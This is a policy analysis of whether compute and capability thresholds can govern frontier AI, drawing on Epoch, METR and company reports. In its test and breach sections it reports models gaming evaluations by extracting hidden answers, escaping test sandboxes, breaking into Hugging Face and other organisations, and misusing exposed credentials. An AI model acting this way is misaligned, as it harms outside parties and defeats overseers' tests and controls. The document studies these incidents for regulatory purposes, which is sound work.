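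In 2025 Epoch AI expected frontier abilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. A release licence that applied only to the leading companies would therefore keep an ability out of general circulation for about four months. To delay it longer, the licence would also have to cover the developers of open-weight models, many of whom are in China.

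### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that a better model doesn't always need more training compute. Epoch thinks it probably took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Until 2025, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much compute for each new generation of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed roughly 2×10^27 FLOP, based on Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar figure of about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training.

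GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, which is about 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. In a direct comparison with GPT-4.5 on particular kinds of work, Epoch found GPT-5 ahead on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found reasoning techniques that made increasing post-training by a given factor at least as useful as increasing pre-training by the same factor, which cost about 100 times as much. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training, and get the same performance as from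 $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training.

Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. At that rate, the old recipe uses about 2.9×10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the American threshold, and the new one uses about 3.1×10^25, less than a third of the threshold, although the two models perform equally well. The state laws count post-training compute, but it barely changes the total at this scale. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

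According to Epoch, OpenAI used a smaller training run because it was under pressure from competitors and had neither the time nor enough suitable training data to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It did not set out to make a smaller model. Commercial pressure was enough to produce the smaller run, and no legal threshold at 10^26 was in force.

Figures that OpenAI published in late 2026 help show where the proxy broke down. They give its models' perplexity after pre-training, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity therefore reflects the loss that links compute to capability in Heim and Koessler's chain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If he is right, nearly all of OpenAI's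 progress in that period came from post-training, and neither compute nor loss would have revealed much of it. He also passes on the concern that the two models divide text into pieces differently, which affects their scores.

Epoch expected the exception to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would reach 10 per cent after four months and equal it after eight, and further increases would then raise the total substantially. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz also sees pre-training improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Training compute may have become a better proxy for capability again during 2026, but checking that would require compute figures for the newer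 models.

The compute count for a single training run also leaves out the experiments behind it. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the training compute of its flagship model fell. A trigger based on a company's research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would have reflected the increase.

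### Running a finished model for longer

Using more inference compute on each question also raises a finished model's ability, and this effect is older than language models. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go, was far stronger when it searched ahead before each move than when it used its trained network alone, and it improved with more search time.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes between sequential and parallel methods. In a sequential method, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning, so it can break a problem into steps and build on intermediate results. In a parallel method, it makes several separate attempts, and the operator picks one.

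Simple probability shows why parallel attempts help. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and someone can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts suit attacks on software well, because an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked.

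Where nobody can check the answers, the operator can have the model attempt a question several times and take the majority answer. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 5 attempts is right 68 per cent of the time and the majority of 25 about 85 per cent. But if each attempt is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to about 15 per cent with 25 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts come from the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, so actual gains are smaller.

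The theory reproduces researchers' earlier observation that accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. If ten times the compute adds eight percentage points, a hundred times adds 16 and a thousand times adds 24. Each further gain of eight points takes ten times as much compute as the last, which limits how much accuracy an operator can gain this way.

That limit is receding because computing is becoming cheaper and faster. According to Epoch, the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security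 fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. These studies measure the cost and supply of inference more than the ability it adds, so a regulator cannot use them to convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute.

Existing compute thresholds ignore the ability a model gains from computation at inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The American state laws leave it out too. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. Ansari presents these figures as an illustration, not a measurement.

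Adding inference to the count would not solve the problem, since a model's total inference compute mostly reflects how many people use it. A popular chatbot that answers a billion easy questions would use far more than a single agent that spends a week on one attack. The compute spent on each task would be a closer proxy, but only the operator can see it, and anyone can operate an open-weight model. A count of training compute also omits other sources of ability, such as the tools and software that people build around a model.

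### No outside estimates for the closed models of 2026

As of early December 2026, a search found no outside estimates of the training compute of this year's closed frontier models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch's public summary still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch does publish test results for the newer models. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24 points above GPT-5. Although compute is supposed to be easier to measure than capability, outsiders have only capability figures for these models.

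Only the developer can easily measure a model's training compute, because companies rarely publish the details an outsider would need to calculate it. Epoch's method of estimating training compute from test scores does not help with reasoning models. They use extra inference compute on each answer, which raises their scores, so the method would overestimate their training compute.

Even for older models, the estimates covered wide ranges. Epoch AI put GPT-4o between 1×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, and the video model Sora Turbo between 10^24 and 10^26, which extends from well below the European threshold to the American one. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, based on test scores, is 6.4×10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. The $200 million in Epoch's later illustration would buy more than four times as much compute at Heim and Koessler's price, or about twice as much if computing cost double,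 and either amount would be above that threshold.

Enforcement of compute thresholds depends on the developers' own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on companies to report their compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking the totals or finding undeclared runs. This may matter little for the largest companies, since nobody doubts that they train models above 10^26 FLOP, and their revenue is public or easy to establish. Enforcement is harder against a smaller developer that trains near the threshold and does not report it. A state attorney general could demand its logs, but would first need a reason to suspect it, and a strong test score is weak evidence that it crossed the threshold, because models of equal ability can differ tenfold in training compute.

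OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity would reflect better pre-training methods as well as larger runs, so a threshold based on it would go out of date more slowly than one based on FLOP. But Mowshowitz points out that it measures only pre-training, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text differently. The scores would also come from the developers.

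The missing figures also make thresholds harder to revise. California's Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by the start of January, cannot tell from public sources how many 2026 models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or whether the most capable ones are among them. If developers had to give regulators their compute totals in confidence, along with their test results, officials could estimate the yearly gain in efficiency themselves instead of choosing between published figures that range from 3 to 60.

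## Capability tests and the decisions companies based on them

Officials can find far more published information about the capabilities of the 2026 models than about their training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of their tests and use the results to decide whether a model has reached one of their own capability thresholds.

### How a capability test works

A tester first turns the threshold into tasks. For a cyber threshold, the tasks might be to find flaws in a copy of a real program and write working attacks on them. The tester gives the model a computer, tools and a budget, and lets it attempt each task several times. A program or an expert then marks the results. Testers usually want a version of the model without its normal safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task.

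METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, summarises its results on software tasks as a 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not the time the model itself spends working. METR has models attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the successes. In simplified form:

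chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 4 hours and k at 1, a model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. METR estimates h from the observed successes.

A capability test normally gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may still succeed with other tools or more attempts, or if somebody else writes better instructions or builds better software around it. The developer may also release improvements later.

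A test can also miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task 2 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of failing all of 20 test runs, but a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if an attacker lets it try 200 times. Testers can narrow this gap with more runs, but they cannot prove that a model will never succeed.

The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine, and a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Models also sometimes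 recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic thinks this makes the real-world behaviour of its newest models harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different time horizons. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

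| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or longer, so the results on a few long tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

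If a law required a licence to release any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need one under two of the three scoring rules but not under METR's usual one. Legislators would therefore have to specify how to score cheating, and the right rule depends on the danger the law is meant to address. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants software written, because it gets nothing from a model that cheats. But a model that breaks into the system marking its answers is using some of the skill that a cyber threshold is meant to detect.

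METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that continues the trend, but it would work badly for the first model to depart from it.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

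### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Software tests can run entirely on computers, but a threshold about helping a novice make a biological weapon also depends on how well people can do the physical work, which a written test of the model cannot measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the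 filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who marked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they did not finish it.

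Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore make success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, but the results do count against a very large one.

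The results also apply only to models from mid-2025. Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last two weeks or so, and Claude Opus 4.1 for less than a week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because better models, more practice or software built for laboratory work could increase the help a novice gets. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

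The trial's design suits a threshold such as OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" unusually well, because the group without AI shows what novices could have done anyway. Benchmarks lack this comparison. Models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests before the trial, yet participants found them unreliable at choosing DNA fragments and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

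Such a trial is also slow. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. Requiring a trial like this before each release would delay a model by several months, while relying on the most recent published trial would mean judging new models by the performance of old ones.

Companies therefore use quicker exercises. Anthropic had teams of experts use its Mythos 5.2 model on difficult problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and one involving rare earths. According to passages from the company's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants in the virus exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders scored no report higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The passages describe no comparison group, and participants' opinions about what they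 could have done alone are much weaker evidence than results from people who worked without the model.

### Ratings from July 2025 to November 2026

The table lists the main decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made about their own thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers producing known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 level covers developing new ones.

| Date | Company and model | Decision | What followed |
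|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | Release with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber, as a precaution | Release with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, all models | Dropped its commitment to pause on its own | No immediate effect on any model |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cyber | Pause in work that did not meet new security rules |
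| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Release, with limited access to cyber abilities |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Release with existing biology safeguards |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra | Critical in cyber | General release with Astra's safeguards |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 and AI research thresholds not reached | Full version for approved organisations only |
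| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, expected models | AI research threshold met | Disclosure to investors |

When OpenAI gave its first two High ratings, it said it could not be sure the models had reached that level, but it applied the safeguards anyway. The July 2025 rating came while the novices in the trial were still working in the laboratory, and the trial later found no large benefit from that summer's models. This suggests the rating was more cautious than necessary for novices at that time, though the trial was too small to prove it.

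Astra was a stronger case. When OpenAI's experts had it attack a well-protected web browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra could do this across many systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to the wording of the company's Critical threshold.

The rating did not keep models of this ability off the market for long. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, also rated Critical, to its paying subscribers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), it costs half as much as the model it replaced, and one of OpenAI's suggested uses is copying details from invoices into accounting software. The release is consistent with the company's rules, which require sufficient safeguards at the Critical level but do not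 forbid releasing such models. The threshold therefore applied to a cheap model as well as the flagship, but the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further layers of monitoring were meant to catch the rest.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

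Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 in tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It still had several weaknesses that, in the company's judgment, had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Because Anthropic named these weaknesses, the finding is more informative than a single score. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2, but wants the company to state in advance what result would count as reaching it.

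Anthropic has never rated a model at its top cyber level, while OpenAI has rated two at Critical. This does not show that Anthropic's models are weaker, because the companies define these levels differently. Anthropic's level requires a model to carry out cyber operations completely autonomously, with new offensive capabilities and the ability to adapt and persist. A regulator would have to give both companies the same definition and tests before using their ratings as a common trigger.

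Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 altered what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic reasoned that a pause makes little sense if a competitor close behind carries on. That is a serious argument against relying on voluntary thresholds, and it also supports a law that binds every developer.

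As with compute thresholds, lighter consequences give a company less reason to avoid the trigger, in this case by withholding a rating.

### A threshold of two with an estimate of 1.88

Unlike most capability thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, because it concerns whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When METR refitted its model 100 times, the factor was 2 or more in 32 of the refits.

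Anthropic stated in its report on Mythos 5.2 that internal use of the model did not double the pace. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could say this with confidence given the interval around METR's estimate. That estimate was for a more capable, unreleased Anthropic model, although Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close.

The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. In August, OpenAI began to act once it could not rule out that Astra was above the threshold. By that standard, an interval that extends to 2.28 would be enough to treat a threshold of 2 as reached. If the best estimate had to be above the threshold, the same data would lead to the opposite decision.

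The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies if the company observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic said it based its determination on what it expected from future models.

In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its rate of development until after they occurred.

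### The Hugging Face breach

A capability threshold can apply only once there is a model to test, and a model can do damage before the tests are finished, as one did in July 2026.

OpenAI was running a test of cyber ability called ExploitGym inside its own research systems, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had weakened their tendency to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the filters it uses for the public. The test environment had no direct internet access. According to the company's disclosure, OpenAI (2026), the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, worked out that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into the platform's systems to get them. They also misused accounts on other services with login details they had found publicly exposed.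 Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

The models broke into another company in July to get hidden answers so they could cheat. Sol had also cheated in METR's June evaluation, where it extracted hidden answers from the testing software.

Sol had a High rating at the time, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards only before release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence only for release. Such a law would not have applied to the more capable model, which was an internal prototype.

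Testers remove a model's safeguards so that the result comes closer to its full ability, but this also removes protection against the model during the test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it applied to public use at the time would have prevented the breach. A virology laboratory faces a similar problem when it studies how dangerous a new virus is, but regulators can require the laboratory to work behind barriers suited to the worst plausible result.

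Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI's models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Capability thresholds do not measure alignment, so a developer could have interpreted every warning correctly and still found that no threshold applied.

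OpenAI later tested for this behaviour by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and leaving opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. By this measure Astra was both more capable than Sol and less likely to misuse its ability, yet a trigger based only on capability would treat it as the more dangerous of the two.

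Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. In September it said it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models partly because of uncertainty after such incidents. Its ratings of the models' chemical and biological capability played no part in the incidents.

### Acting before the tests are finished

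Companies can address the timing problem by acting before they have proof. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of striking test results. It immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it rated Astra Critical 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for the final rating, that work would have continued under the old rules through most of August.

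OpenAI's larger pauses are weaker evidence for the reply, because an accident had already happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. Even the 7 August precaution came after Astra existed and had shown what it could do. A precautionary rating shortens the time between the first signs of a danger and the response, but it does nothing about dangers that appear before the first tests.

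Despite the controls introduced in August, another incident occurred on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

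Developers could reduce the delay by testing partly trained models at regular intervals, or by tracking a measure such as perplexity continuously during pre-training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki would use perplexity to set common limits, which developers would agree not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, where lower is better. Pachocki reports important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and expects more between about 0.68 and 0.7. A developer could stop a run before the model reached a limit. But the limits would miss abilities that come from later training, as Pachocki acknowledges, and no other developer had agreed to them when he published the proposal in November.

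Companies can act even earlier by using forecasts. Anthropic's determination about AI research concerned models that did not yet exist. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The six-week delay is significant because he estimates that leading American companies are only a few months apart.

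These examples show that a company can take precautions before a test result requires them. But an inspector could not have ordered either decision on the basis of a measured fact, because nobody can check a forecast about future models in advance. Anthropic could also have decided not to postpone, because under its policy since February it no longer promises to pause on its own.

### Who decides

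HHS decides which pathogens belong on the health list and which weakened strains to exclude, but an AI developer decides whether its own product has reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, is made up of company leaders.

The developer can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company policies, records how the wording of the weapons threshold changed. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The old version described a model that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version describes one that could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon.

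A model that greatly speeds up a competent team's work but cannot replace a leading specialist might meet the old description and not the new one. Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model's weaknesses limited its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, a reason that closely follows the new wording. This does not make the judgement wrong, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model met it.

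Three outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. They can publicly contradict a company, as far as their agreements allow, but none of them can stop a release.

Companies have some advantages over HHS. HHS took more than nine years to bring the SARS virus under its rules, while OpenAI took 25 days to turn a suspicion about Astra into a rating. Companies also have the model, staff and computing needed to run the tests, and both companies have accepted costly delays. They are less reliable when a decision is close, because the company that would lose money from a higher rating also interprets the uncertainty.

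Amodei now wants governments to take over part of this role. Mathur reports that under Amodei's proposal, public agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and developers would have to assess security and alignment risks before they began training a model or used it internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. The proposal would cover the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which a licence for release would not.
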